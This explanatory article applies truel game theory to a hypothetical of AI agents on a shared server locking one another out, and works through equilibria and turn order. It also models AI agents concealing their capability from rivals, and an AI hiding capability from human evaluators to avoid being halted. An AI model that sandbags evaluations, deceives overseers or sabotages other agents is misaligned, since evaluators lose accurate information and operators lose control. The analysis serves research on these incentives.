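# Standoffs between three or more AI agents of unequal capability

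## The three-way duel as a model of a standoff

In a standoff, each of several agents can disable others, but none can do so without risk to itself. When there are three agents rather than two, each must decide whom to attack as well as whether to attack, and a good choice depends on what the other two will do next. Game theorists model this as a truel, a duel between three players in which each can choose a target. The theory is decades older than AI agents, but programs built on language models now act on shared computer systems with wide permissions and can end up in the same position.

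Suppose a company runs three such agents on one server. Each has been told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, but only one version can run at a time. Each agent has administrator rights, so it can close the others' accounts, change their keys or stop their processes. An agent can finish its job if it shuts out both of the others, but it can do nothing more once it loses its own access. The example is based on an experiment in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude.

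An attack on this server is an attempt to lock another agent out of the shared system, and it corresponds to a shot in the truel. An attempt can fail because the target has a second account or a script that restores its rights, or because the attacker gets a command wrong. Capability in the truel is the probability that an attempt works, called the player's accuracy (or "marksmanship" in some papers). It covers only skill at locking out rivals, so an agent could write far better code than the others and still have low accuracy. A successful lockout is an elimination, survival means keeping one's access, and the winner is the last agent that still has it. An agent holds fire when it spends its turn on its own work and leaves the others alone. The model is inexact, since a real lockout can be partial or reversed, but it is close enough to apply the truel's questions to software agents.

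### The rules

The three players are A, B and C, with accuracies a > b > c, so A is the strongest and C the weakest. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* sets out the standard game. All players know all three accuracies. They take turns, and on each turn a player either attacks one surviving opponent or passes. An attack either eliminates its target or has no effect. Play continues until one player remains. That player wins and the other two lose, regardless of which of them was eliminated first. Each player tries to maximize its own probability of winning.

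In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, the physicists Amengual and Toral explicitly make a further assumption, that a player is equally accurate against either opponent. The model therefore has no separate measure of defence, so it cannot represent an agent that is poor at attacking but hard to remove.

Versions of the game differ mainly in who acts when. In a random order, the next player to act is drawn by lot from the survivors. In a fixed order, the players repeat a set sequence, skipping anyone who is out. In a simultaneous version, all survivors fire at once. Ferguson sets this version aside because it can end with nobody left. Some authors limit the number of rounds, forbid passing, or change what the players want. A result for one order of play often fails for another, so a claim about "the truel" means little unless it specifies the version.

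### Where the problem comes from

Ferguson traces the truel to a puzzle that Kinnaird published in 1946, in which the contestants shoot at each other's balloons. Leo Moser solved a version of it, framed as a dart game, in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 1948. The economist Martin Shubik introduced the random order in 1954 in "Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?", where the most accurate player in his numerical example had the lowest chance of winning. The statistician Frederick Mosteller included the problem in a 1965 collection as the "three-cornered duel", but Shubik's term, "truel", became the usual name. Toral and Amengual date that term to the 1960s in *Distribution of winners in truel games*.

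*On the Nash Equilibria of a Duel with Terminal Payoffs* (Kehagias, 2023) credits the mathematician D. Marc Kilgour with the first rigorous analysis of the three-way duel, or truel. *The simultaneous truel* (Kilgour, 1971) found that in many cases the poorest marksman is the most likely to survive when all three choose their targets rationally. Papers on the sequential game followed in 1975 and 1978. Later authors have used truels to model political conflict, competition between firms, the spread of opinions and the persistence of weak competitors in biology.

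### Equilibrium and reasoning backwards

A strategy is a complete rule for what a player does in each situation it may face. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own alone. To test a set of strategies, one fixes two players' strategies, checks whether the third could do better by changing its own, and repeats this for each player. An equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, because the definition covers only changes by one player at a time, and two players might both gain by changing their strategies together.

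When a game has a last move, one can find an equilibrium by working out what the last player would do, treating that as known, and repeating the process for each earlier player. *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) applies this method to a truel in which all three players are perfect shots and each has a single turn, in the order 1, 2, 3. Each player wants above all to survive, then wants as few others as possible to survive, and, if one opponent must remain, prefers it to be a particular one.

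Suppose player 3 would rather eliminate player 2 than player 1. If everyone is still alive on the last turn, player 3 shoots player 2. Player 2 can foresee this, and shooting player 1 would not help, because player 3 would then have only player 2 to aim at. Player 2 therefore shoots player 3. Player 1 passes, because shooting either opponent would leave the other with a turn and only player 1 to aim at. Player 2 then shoots player 3, no turns remain, and player 1 survives.

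This depends on which opponent each player most wants to eliminate. If players 2 and 3 would both rather eliminate player 1 than each other, player 2 can safely pass and leave the shot to player 3, and player 1 can do nothing to save itself.

A truel with unlimited turns has no last move to reason back from, but it must become a duel before anyone can win. One can therefore solve each possible duel first, then use the results as the values of the positions that follow a hit.

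### The duel

Let A and B be the only players left, and take the random order first. At each turn a fair coin decides who acts. With probability a/2 the coin picks A and A hits. With probability b/2 it picks B and B hits. Otherwise both are still standing, and A's prospects are exactly what they were before the turn. Writing P for A's probability of winning, this gives

P = a/2 + (1 − (a + b)/2) × P,

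and solving for P gives

P = a/(a + b).

The stronger player is always more likely to win, and the odds depend only on the ratio of the two accuracies. Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.4 give odds of two to one, and so do 0.08 and 0.04, though the second duel lasts ten times as long on average.

In a fixed order the players alternate. Let the first to act have accuracy p and the second q, and write f for the first player's probability of winning. The first player wins at once with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) both players miss, and the first player is back where it began, with the turn in hand. Ferguson therefore writes

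f = p + (1 − p)(1 − q) × f,

so that

f = p/(1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, derive the same formula differently, by giving each player a finite number of bullets and letting that number grow to infinity.

The same player going second wins with probability (1 − q) × f. The only disadvantage of going second is the risk of being hit by the opponent's first shot, and a player who passes in a duel takes that risk and gains nothing. Amengual and Toral therefore treat the duel as a game without a decision, in which each player shoots at the only opponent.

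When is a weaker player who goes first the favourite? Let B start against A. In any one round B wins with probability b. A wins with probability (1 − b) × a, because A gets a turn only if B has missed. If both miss, the next round offers the same odds again. B is therefore the favourite when b > (1 − b) × a, and rearranging gives

b > a/(1 + a).

Against a perfect shot, B needs an accuracy above one half. Flitney and Abbott give a case exactly on the boundary, in which a player with accuracy 1/3 shoots first against one with accuracy 1/2. Each wins in the first round with probability 1/3, and both survive it with probability 1/3, so the duel is even. When accuracies are low, the threshold is close to the opponent's accuracy (0.091 against an opponent with 0.1), so shooting first makes up for only a small difference in skill.

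When the players are more accurate, the order of turns can matter more than skill. The table shows the weaker player's chance of winning against an opponent with accuracy 0.8. The threshold against this opponent is 0.44.

| Weaker player's accuracy | Random order | Weaker player first | Weaker player second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 33% | 45% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 56% | 11% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 65% | 13% |

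If a coin decides only who starts and the players then alternate, the weaker player's chance is the average of the last two columns. At accuracy 0.4 it is 27%, which is lower than in the fully random order, where the stronger player may have to wait several turns before shooting back.

The claim that duellists always shoot needs qualification. Kehagias studies a duel in which both players act simultaneously, killing the opponent brings a reward and being killed brings a loss. If each player's behaviour can depend only on who is still alive, the only equilibrium is for both to shoot every time. If players can also respond to what the opponent did earlier, and the loss from being killed is large enough, there are equilibria in which neither ever shoots, because each would start shooting if the other did. This cannot happen in the standard truel, where a duel with two survivors has no winner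 and so is worth nothing to either.

### What a third player changes

Adding a third player does not by itself change the ranking. Toral and Amengual analyze the random-order truel for players who pick their targets at random, and each player's chance of winning is again proportional to its accuracy: a/(a + b + c) for A, and likewise for the others. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the chances are 44%, 33% and 22%. The ranking can change when players choose their targets deliberately.

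A hit ends a duel, but in a truel it leaves one opponent standing, who may be the next to act if the order is fixed. Flitney and Abbott use accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for C, B and A, who act in that order. If C opens by hitting B, the turn passes to A, who never misses, so C is certain to lose. If C hits A instead, B acts next, and the duel formula gives C a 1/7 chance of winning. C would have a better chance if someone else removed the opponent and C took the first shot in the remaining duel: 1/3 against A or 3/7 against B.

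When the order is random, this disadvantage disappears, because the attacker is as likely as the surviving opponent to act next. The choice of target still matters because it determines whom the attacker will face. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 for A, B and C, A wins 57% of random-order duels against B and 67% against C, so A does better to remove B first.

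## Why the strongest agent is attacked first

In a random-order truel, A does better to remove B first, because C is the easier opponent in a duel. B and C can reason in the same way and aim at A, because each would rather face the other in the duel. Game theorists call this the strongest-opponent strategy. It leaves two players shooting at A, one at B and none at C.

The biologist Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, explains that a player's choice of target matters only for the duel that follows a hit. The player should therefore shoot at whichever opponent would be harder to beat in that duel, regardless of where the other two are aiming. A should shoot at B even if B is shooting at C instead of A.

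No player gains by holding fire in this version. C's best possible position is a duel with B, and hitting A creates that duel immediately, while passing changes nothing. When the order is fixed, the weakest player can gain by passing, because a hit may give a dangerous opponent the next turn.

### Accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5

Toral and Amengual use an example in which A never misses, B hits with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.5. The game has seven possible states: all three players are in, one of three pairs is left, or one of three players has won. Each hit removes one player. A miss leaves the state unchanged, so misses prolong the game without affecting who wins. Since each player is equally likely to get the next turn, the chance of making the first hit is proportional to accuracy. The accuracies add up to 2.3, so A makes the first hit with probability 1/2.3, or 43%, B with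 probability 35% and C with probability 22%.

Suppose all three agents start with random targets, then switch one at a time to the target that suits them best. The table shows how their chances of winning change.

| Who has switched | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 43.5% | 34.8% | 21.7% |
| A, now aiming at B | 45.9% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| B as well, now aiming at A | 36.2% | 28.1% | 35.7% |
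| C as well, now aiming at A | 29.0% | 34.8% | 36.2% |

Every switch helps the player who makes it. After the third switch, no player can do better by changing only its own target, so the players are in equilibrium. At this equilibrium, the weaker a player is, the more likely it is to win. C's own switch raises its chance of winning by only about half a percentage point. Nearly all of its improvement comes from A and B targeting each other.

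In the last row, A and B never face each other in a duel. If A makes the first hit, B is out, and A beats C two times in three. If B or C makes the first hit, A is out, and B beats C 62% of the time. C is more likely to lose either duel, but it always reaches one, whereas A and B must first survive being shot at.

Toral and Amengual give the general formulas for this equilibrium:

A: a²/((a + c)(a + b + c))

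B: b/(a + b + c)

C: c(2a + c)/((a + c)(a + b + c))

The formula for B, the middle player, is the same as when everyone picks targets at random. Deliberate targeting therefore leaves B's chance unchanged and moves part of the strongest player's chance to the weakest player, 14.5 percentage points in the example.

### When the strongest is still the favourite

B and C aim at A whatever the three accuracies are, but A is not always the least likely to win. Archetti derives the conditions for C to be the favourite. C's accuracy must exceed 0.414 times A's, which puts C ahead of A, and it must also exceed

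b/2 − a + √(a² + b²/4),

which puts C ahead of B. With a = 1 and b = 0.8 the second threshold is 0.477, so C only just qualifies in Toral and Amengual's example. At 0.45 it would fall behind B. Any of the three can be the favourite:

| Accuracies of A, B and C | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.5 | 29% | 35% | 36% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.2 | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.3 | 43% | 28% | 29% |

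Toral and Amengual map these regions for every combination of b and c with a = 1. The strongest player is the favourite in about 52% of the map, the weakest in 28%, and the middle player in 19%. Only the ratios of the accuracies matter, so the same shares hold if one draws all three accuracies at random between 0 and 1.

They also study a league in which each game brings together three players from a large population, with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most accurate players still win most often, even though everyone aims at the strongest opponent. By the formulas above, a player that never misses wins about 42% of its games, against 52% if everyone picked targets at random. Being the common target therefore cuts its lead over an equal one-third share by about half. The full reversal happens only when the three players have fairly similar skill.

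Archetti's conditions for an evolving population show, in one case, how much better a player must be for its skill to outweigh the extra attention it attracts. Against two opponents of equal accuracy, a stronger player wins more than a third of the time only if it is more than twice as accurate as they are. A player slightly weaker than the two wins almost half the time, because the other two shoot at each other, so it always reaches the final duel. If an operator replaced one of three identical agents with a version 50% better at locking out rivals, the new agent would be less likely to survive than the old one, provided that the other two could tell it was stronger and chose their targets well.

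Players might avoid attacking A because attacking a strong opponent is dangerous in itself. Archetti tests this with a version in which the target shoots back immediately with its full accuracy. For accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the chances of survival become 19%, 20% and 40%, and in the remaining games nobody survives. The weakest player's lead is much larger than under the ordinary rules, where the same accuracies give 30%, 33% and 37%, because A and B now damage each other whenever either of them attacks. If retaliation is perfect, however, a player does equally well by attacking either opponent, so Archetti has to assume that the attacker keeps some small advantage over the target to preserve the preference for attacking the stronger one.

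### Four or more players

With a fourth player, the strongest opponent is no longer always the best target, because a hit now leads to a truel, where being the weakest helps. For example, A, B, C and D might have accuracies of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If C removes A, C becomes the middle player of the remaining three and wins 33% of the time. Removing D makes C the weakest and raises that to 46%, so C should shoot at D.

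Archetti finds a general rule for players of similar skill: each should aim at the player ranked just below it, except the weakest, who should aim at the strongest. With four players, A shoots at B, B at C, C at D and D at A. The truel strategy of aiming at the strongest opponent is a special case. There, B aims at A instead of C because a hit leads straight to a duel, and B would rather duel C than A.

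The difference matters for the results. Aiming at the strongest survivor is a plausible habit, but with four closely matched players it is not an equilibrium, since C would do better to aim at D. If everyone followed it, the reversal would also be more extreme:

| | A (1) | B (0.9) | C (0.8) | D (0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aim at the strongest | 7% | 15% | 33% | 45% |
| Each aims at its best target | 18% | 21% | 27% | 34% |

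The ranking is still reversed in the second row, but A's chance is more than twice as high. A faces one attacker instead of three, and that attacker is the least accurate player.

Archetti finds some support for the rule in fights between red deer, where stags prefer to challenge the stag just below them in rank. The weakest stags seldom fight, so observers have too little data to say whether they prefer to challenge the strongest.

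When skills differ widely, there may be no simple rule for choosing a target. *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (Mastrakoulis and Kehagias, 2024) proves that a game with any number of players, a fixed shooting order and no passing always has an equilibrium in which each player shoots at the opponent whose removal leaves the shooter best placed in the smaller game that follows. Finding that target requires solving every smaller game first. With three players it is again the strongest opponent, but with more players it follows no single pattern in the paper's computed examples.

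In one of these games, two players never miss and the other two have accuracies of 0.7 and 0.5. The player with 0.7 moves first, and its best target is the weakest player. If it eliminated one of the perfect shooters, the other would target it next, but while both are alive, they are each other's main threat. It wins 66% of the time by leaving them alone.

When four players have accuracies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.70, the three weak players all shoot at the strong one, because none of them wants to face it with only one other player left to draw its fire. This is close to an alliance, though they have no agreement and each follows its own interest. The strong player still wins between 49% and 67% of the time, depending on who starts. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias add that games of this kind are a small and unrepresentative part of the whole. They also found circles like Archetti's, including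 one with five players whose accuracies run from 0.25 down to 0.04, but they could not find a condition that predicts when a circle will appear.

In a group of four or more agents, the most capable one takes most of the attacks when it is far ahead of several weak rivals or when the others follow a crude rule. If the agents are closely matched and look one step further ahead, the attacks spread out.

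### Being weaker and looking weaker

If the strongest player in a truel draws the most fire, it might gain by being less accurate. Against opponents with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5, a player with perfect accuracy wins 29% of the time. With an accuracy of 0.79 it is the middle player and wins 38%, and with 0.49 it is the weakest and wins 44%. Lower accuracy helps only when it changes the player's rank. As long as the ranking stays the same, a more accurate player always does better, so the ideal accuracy is just below a rival's.

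A player does even better if it keeps its skill but hides it. Suppose the same player never misses, but both opponents believe its accuracy is 0.49. The opponent with accuracy 0.8 now shoots at the one with accuracy 0.5, which shoots back. The player wins 63% of the time, more than twice as often as when its opponents know its skill. The deception only has to last until the first elimination, because the two remaining players can only shoot at each other.

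The standard truel excludes this, since every player knows everyone's accuracy. Archetti notes that the assumption suits signs of strength that an animal cannot fake, such as body size or antlers, and that cheating would need a separate analysis. An AI agent's skill at locking out others is much harder to see than these traits, so its rivals would have to infer it from reputation, test results or past behavior.

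People have applied the same idea to politics, law and business. *Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) surveys uses of the truel, including one from legal studies in which the party with the best prospects hires lobbyists and buys advertisements to persuade the legislature that it is at a disadvantage. The paper also describes a model of commercial competition in which firms that care enough about future profits concentrate on fighting their strongest rival. This strengthens the weak firms and weakens the strongest, and all of them stay in the market.

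Ferguson analyzes a game in which three players choose their accuracies in turn, each knowing the earlier choices. No two may choose the same accuracy. They then play the random-order truel. In equilibrium, the first player chooses 0.5, the second chooses 1 and the third chooses a value just under 0.5. Their chances of winning are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, respectively.

The first player settles for an accuracy of 0.5 because if it picked anything higher, the second would go just below it and the third just below the second. The first would then be the strongest of three nearly equal players and win about one game in six, while the third would win almost half. Once the first player has chosen 0.5, the second does at least as well by choosing perfect accuracy as by undercutting it. Going below 0.5 would only reduce the first player's own chance of winning.

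The last player to choose its accuracy does best by making itself the weakest, but this result depends on the order of play. Ferguson also solves a fixed-order version in which the least accurate player shoots first and may pass. In that version, the players choose accuracies of about 0.20, 0.47 and 1, and the last to choose, now with perfect accuracy, wins 42% of the time.

### A capable AI that hides its capability

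*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) formally models concealment by an AI. Its players are humans and a single AI, not three rival agents, and the AI's danger is that the humans will halt it.

In the model, an AI has either high or low capability and is either aligned, meaning that it cares about how humans fare, or misaligned. These two properties are independent. A highly capable AI can show its capability in an evaluation or hide it. Hiding lowers its payoff, and the evaluation detects hiding with some probability. Humans see the result and decide whether to halt the AI or let it continue. If they halt it, everyone's payoff is zero. Letting it continue benefits humans unless it is both highly capable and misaligned, in which case it harms them. The AI always gains from continuing.

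Mohseni assumes that humans would halt an AI if they knew it was highly capable but did not know whether it was aligned. Highly capable AIs must also be rare enough that humans let an AI with a low score continue, and an AI must lose less by hiding its capability than the value of continuing multiplied by the probability of escaping detection. Under these conditions, every highly capable AI hides its capability, whether or not it is aligned, in every equilibrium where no player randomizes.

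The proof rules out the other ways humans might respond. Suppose they halted AIs with low scores. Hiding would then be pointless, so low scores would come only from AIs of low capability, and humans would want those to continue. Now suppose they let AIs with high scores continue. Again no AI would hide, so high scores would come from all the highly capable AIs, which humans would rather halt. The only consistent policy is to halt after a high score and continue after a low one, and this policy makes hiding worthwhile.

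An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the conditions are. Suppose humans gain 1 from an AI that has low capability or is aligned, and lose 5 from one that is highly capable and misaligned. If 30% of AIs are misaligned, a highly capable AI is worth −0.8 to humans on average, so they would halt it. If evaluations catch half of the AIs that hide their capability, humans will still let low-scoring AIs continue as long as fewer than about 71% of AIs are highly capable. An AI will hide its capability if hiding loses it less than half of what it would gain from continuing. If one AI in five is highly capable, hiding lowers the humans' expected payoff from 0.80 to 0.72.

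Mohseni concludes that concealment is no evidence of misalignment, because aligned and misaligned AIs hide their capabilities alike. Mohseni also advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to look weak. This argument about incentives assumes that the AI values continuing to operate and can foresee the rule. Mohseni cites earlier work in which researchers got language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests as evidence that concealment is possible in practice.

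Mohseni's model applies only partly to rival agents. In both settings, an agent can gain by looking weak because others respond to the capability they see. In a truel, though, looking weak diverts the attack to another agent, which may be eliminated. The AI in Mohseni's model has no rival who could be targeted instead, and the humans face no risk of being halted.

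## When the weakest agent gains by holding fire

When players take turns in a fixed order, a player that removes one opponent gives the next turn to the other. The weakest player can avoid this by leaving the first hit to its rivals, who are aiming at each other. On the shared server, the weakest agent would carry on with its own rewrite while the other two try to lock each other out.

### One example, branch by branch

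In Flitney and Abbott's example, C, B and A act in that order, with accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. B and A aim at each other while all three remain, so every branch ends in a duel between C and one of them. Against B, C wins with probability 3/7 if it shoots first and 1/7 if it shoots second. Against A, C wins with probability 1/3 if it shoots first and 0 if it shoots second.

Suppose C passes. B hits A with probability 2/3, and C then has the first shot against B. If B misses, A removes B without fail, and C has the first shot against A. C therefore wins with probability

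2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 0.397.

Suppose C shoots at A instead. If it hits, B has the first shot in the duel. If it misses, the position is the same as if C had passed. This gives

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or 0.312.

If C shoots at B and hits, A acts next and C is certain to lose. A miss again leaves C where a pass would have left it:

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 0.265.

C makes this choice only once. A never misses, so one player is out before C's second turn.

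| C's first move | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 22.2% | 38.1% | 39.7% |
| Shoot at A | 14.8% | 54.0% | 31.2% |
| Shoot at B | 48.1% | 25.4% | 26.5% |

C's shot at A mostly helps B. B's chance rises by 16 percentage points, and about half of that gain comes from C's own chance. Shooting at B is even worse for C. Dorraki and colleagues note that when A never misses, aiming at B is exactly as bad for C as aiming at itself.

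Passing works because whoever makes the first hit has just used its turn. C then shoots first in the duel, whichever opponent is left.

### When C should pass

*Game of the truel* (Xu, 2012) examines when the worst shot should fire into the air in a version of this puzzle from Simon Singh's book on Fermat's Last Theorem. A general rule for the standard truel follows from the branches above.

Let V be C's chance of winning after it passes, and D its chance in a duel with B in which B shoots first. If C shoots at A, it gets D when it hits and V when it misses, so its chance is

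c × D + (1 − c) × V.

The value to C of shooting at A always lies between D and V. C should therefore pass when V is larger than D and shoot at A when V is smaller. In the example, V is 0.397 and D is 0.143, so C should pass. Shooting at B is never C's best move, because a hit leaves C in a duel with A in which A shoots first, and C's chance of winning that duel is lower than D.

When A never misses, the comparison is easy to write out. Let F be C's chance in a duel with B when C shoots first. After a pass, either B hits A and C has the first shot at B, or B misses and C gets a single shot at A:

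V = b × F + (1 − b) × c.

In the duel that follows a hit on A, C gets its turn only if B's opening shot misses:

D = (1 − b) × F.

If b is at least 1/2, the first term of V is at least as large as D and the second term makes V larger, so C should pass, however poor a shot it is.

An accuracy of 1/2 for B is more than the rule needs. Substituting the duel formula for F shows that C should pass when

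c > (1 − 3b + b²)/(1 − b)².

When b exceeds 0.382, the right-hand side is negative and C always passes. When b is below about 0.318, the right-hand side is greater than b, so C, whose accuracy is less than b, always shoots at A. Between these values, the choice depends on C's accuracy, and a weaker C has more reason to shoot. If b is 0.35, for instance, C should pass if its accuracy is above 0.17 and shoot if it is lower. A very poor shot needs several attempts to win any duel. It will often get them against B but never against A, so removing A matters more to it than shooting first.

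### A case where C should shoot

Let A be a perfect shot again, but give B an accuracy of 0.3 and C one of 0.2. C's chance in a duel with B is 0.455 if C shoots first, and 0.7 × 0.455 = 0.318 if B does. Passing gives C

0.3 × 0.455 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.276,

which is less than 0.318, so C should shoot at A. Its chance is then

0.2 × 0.318 + 0.8 × 0.276 = 0.285.

B is now too weak to rely on. If C holds fire, B has a 70% chance of missing A, which would leave C with one poor shot at an opponent that never misses. Shooting at A adds a second attempt to hit it and raises C's chance of winning by less than one percentage point, while A's chance falls from 56% to 45% and B's rises from 16% to 27%.

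In Ferguson's example, where the accuracies are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the least accurate player, C, fires into the ground until one opponent is out, and wins 48% of the time if A and B are equally likely to start. Ferguson writes that the least accurate player always does this, but the case of 0.3 and 0.2 shows that this is not true in general.

### Why B cannot afford to pass

Passing does not help B in the first example. If B passes after C has passed, A is certain to eliminate B. The same happens if B shoots at C, whether or not it hits. B can win only by hitting A, and shooting at A gives it a 38% chance of winning.

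B should also shoot at A when A is not a perfect shot. B's best possible position is a duel with C in which B shoots first. If B passes, it must survive A's shot to have a chance of getting there, and it survives with probability 1 − a. If B hits A, it has to survive only C's shot to reach that position, and it survives with probability 1 − c. Because A is a better shot than C, hitting A always leaves B better off than passing, and missing leaves it no worse off.

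A is in a similar situation. If it passes, it must survive a shot from B, and if it hits B, it must survive one from C. Only C can wait safely, since neither opponent is aiming at it.

### The two equilibria

Kilgour's 1975 paper on the sequential truel found that when the three accuracies differ, there is essentially one equilibrium, and that in many cases the weakest player is the favourite. Toral and Amengual reproduce the result for the order C, B, A. Depending on the accuracies, the equilibrium takes one of two forms. Either all three players aim at their strongest opponent, or A and B aim at each other and C passes. The sign of one expression decides between them:

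g = a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) − b²c − ab(1 − bc).

C shoots at A when g is positive and passes when it is negative. This test rearranges the earlier comparison between D and V and extends it to any value of a. With accuracies of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, g is −0.59, so C passes. With accuracies of 1, 0.3 and 0.2, g is +0.09, so C shoots at A.

The right move does not necessarily make C the favourite:

| Accuracies of A, B and C | C's best move | A wins | B wins | C wins |
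|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.8, 0.5 | Pass | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| 1, 0.5, 0.3 | Pass | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.2 | Pass | 8% | 70% | 22% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.2 | Shoot at A | 45% | 27% | 28% |

In the third row, passing is C's best move, but it cannot make up for a large difference in skill. B usually removes A and then only has to survive one weak shot from C before firing back.

Toral and Amengual also ran their league with this fixed order, in which the least accurate player in each game shoots first. The most frequent winners had an accuracy of about 0.57, whereas under the random order the best shots had won most often. A strong player therefore suffers more from this fixed order than from being the common target alone.

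### How fragile is the advantage?

C's gain from passing depends heavily on how often shots hit. Dividing the accuracies in the first example by ten, to 0.1, 0.067 and 0.033, keeps their ratios the same but makes g positive, so C should shoot at A. A then wins 35.7% of the time, B 34.7% and C 29.6%, so the ranking follows skill again. When most shots miss, the first shot in a duel is worth little, and C has little reason to wait for it. With accuracies in the ratio 3:2:1, C gains by passing only if A hits more than about 21% of the time.

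If most lockout attempts on the server fail, the weakest agent, C, may do better to join the attack on the strongest, A. But if A is barely better than B, C has almost nothing to gain by choosing its opponent and should pass even when accuracies are low.

C also depends on its rivals choosing their targets well. With accuracies of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 again, if A and B each aim at C with probability s while all three are still in, C's chance of winning after it passes falls to (1 − s) × 25/63. If they pick targets by tossing a coin, C wins only 20% of the time and A wins half the games. Passing is still C's best move, since shooting at A would give it 18%, and it remains the best move until s reaches 0.64. But C loses its advantage once s passes 0.16, when its chance drops below one third.

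C's own lack of information is less of a risk. An agent that cannot tell which rival is stronger might choose its target at random, and in the first example this would give it a 29% chance. Dorraki and colleagues simulated a million games for each combination of accuracies for B and C, with A a perfect shot. C was the favourite in only a narrow range of cases when it chose randomly between its opponents. The range was far larger when it always passed than when it always shot at A. Passing is also practical because C does not need to know which rival is stronger.

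A limit on the number of rounds can change C's choice as well. Flitney and Abbott point out that C may then do better to help B against A, particularly if B is a poor shot. Consider their simplest case, in which each player has one shot, A is perfect and the survivors share the prize equally. If C passes, B either hits A, leaving C with half the prize, or misses. A then has no later turn to fear and picks a target by coin toss, so C again gets half the prize, but only half the time:

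V = b/2 + (1 − b)/4.

If C hits A, it must survive B's only shot to get its half:

D = (1 − b)/2.

V is larger when b is above 1/3. The rule is the same as before, and the threshold is close to that of the unlimited game, but it no longer depends on C's accuracy.

All of these calculations work out a player's chance of winning a duel from the same accuracies that apply in the truel. That may not hold for software agents, because one that locks out a rival might take over its permissions and become much more dangerous in the duel. If something other than accuracy determines the chances in the duel, further equilibria can appear. Some truels of this kind have no equilibrium in which each player's behaviour depends only on who is still in and whose turn it is.

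### When the stronger players wait

Kilgour's 1975 result also assumes that players respond only to who is still in and whose turn it is, not to who shot at whom earlier. If players can react to past shots and randomize, the strongest player may become the favourite by a wide margin.

Suppose that A, B and C have accuracies of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and that B acts first, then A, then C. Suppose also that after three passes in a row, the game ends and everyone loses. In the equilibrium where the agents ignore history, A and B shoot at each other, and C wins 81% of the time. A wins only 2% of the time, because it must survive B's shot and then C's.

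The same game has another equilibrium, in which B and A both pass on their first turns. C then has to shoot, because a third pass would end the game with nothing for anyone. It aims at B with probability 0.82 and at A with probability 0.18. If it hits B, A has the next turn and wins. C's first shot alone leads to this outcome in about 66% of games.

C may shoot at B, even though a hit is fatal to C, because a miss can lead B to shoot at A. If C aims at A and misses, B and A both pass again, and C has to take another shot. But if C aims at B and misses, B shoots at A with probability 0.45. That shot starts the fight between A and B that C wants, and C's chance rises to 81%. The prospect of that fight exactly balances the risk of hitting B, so C does equally well with either target.

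The other two players also have no reason to change their behaviour:

- **B** wins about 17% of the time whether it passes or shoots at A on its first turn. If it passes, C may remove A, and B then has the first shot against C.
- **A** could remove B at once, but C would then have the first shot and A would win only 20% of the time. By waiting, it wins 75%.

C is left with 8%, a tenth of what it gets in the other equilibrium.

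This cannot happen if players ignore past play. B would respond the same way to every miss, so C would gain nothing by aiming at B and would always aim at A. A would then do better to shoot B immediately, and the usual fight would begin.

The old and new equilibria both exist for the same accuracies and order of play, and the theory does not determine which one the players will follow. If A never misses and B acts first, A second and C last, the new equilibrium exists whenever C's accuracy is above 0.5. If C acts first under the same rule about three passes, this kind of equilibrium does not arise, because C can pass and leave B and A to decide whether to shoot. If the players can pass indefinitely, however, A and B can pass every time C does. C gets nothing from waiting forever, so it must eventually shoot. A can then be the favourite in any order of play if C is accurate enough.

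C's advantage therefore depends on A and B being unable to wait for C to act. Agents on a shared server could often read in the logs who had attacked whom, which is the information such a strategy requires. They would also need to expect the same pattern of responses from one another without having agreed on it. Aiming at the strongest opponent requires much less, since each player can work out that strategy from the accuracies alone.

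## When acting first pays

In *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel*, the equilibrium in which A and B wait for C exists only if both act before C. The order of turns also matters in the ordinary fight, where A and B shoot at each other. Changing only the order, with the accuracies kept at 1, 2/3 and 1/3, shows which agents benefit from moving first and by how much.

### The same players in a different order

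Three players can take turns in six orders, but here those orders produce only two sets of results. C always passes while all three players remain, so the results depend only on whether A or B acts first.

| Order | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| B acts before A | 22.2% | 38.1% | 39.7% |
| A acts before B | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Random order | 37.5% | 33.3% | 29.2% |

The first row includes the case where C moves first and passes. In the second row, A always removes B. C then has one shot at A and hits with probability 1/3. If it misses, A removes C.

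In the random order, both B and C aim at A. A makes the first hit half the time and then beats C in three duels out of four, so it wins 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 of games. In the other half of games, A is out and B beats C two times in three, so B wins 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 of all games. C wins the remaining 7/24. This is C's worst result in the table, because it can no longer count on shooting first in the duel.

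A gains 44 percentage points by acting before B, and B gains 38 points by acting before A. C gains nothing by acting early, because it is going to pass. But it gains six points if B acts before A, because it is then more likely to end up in a duel with B than with A.

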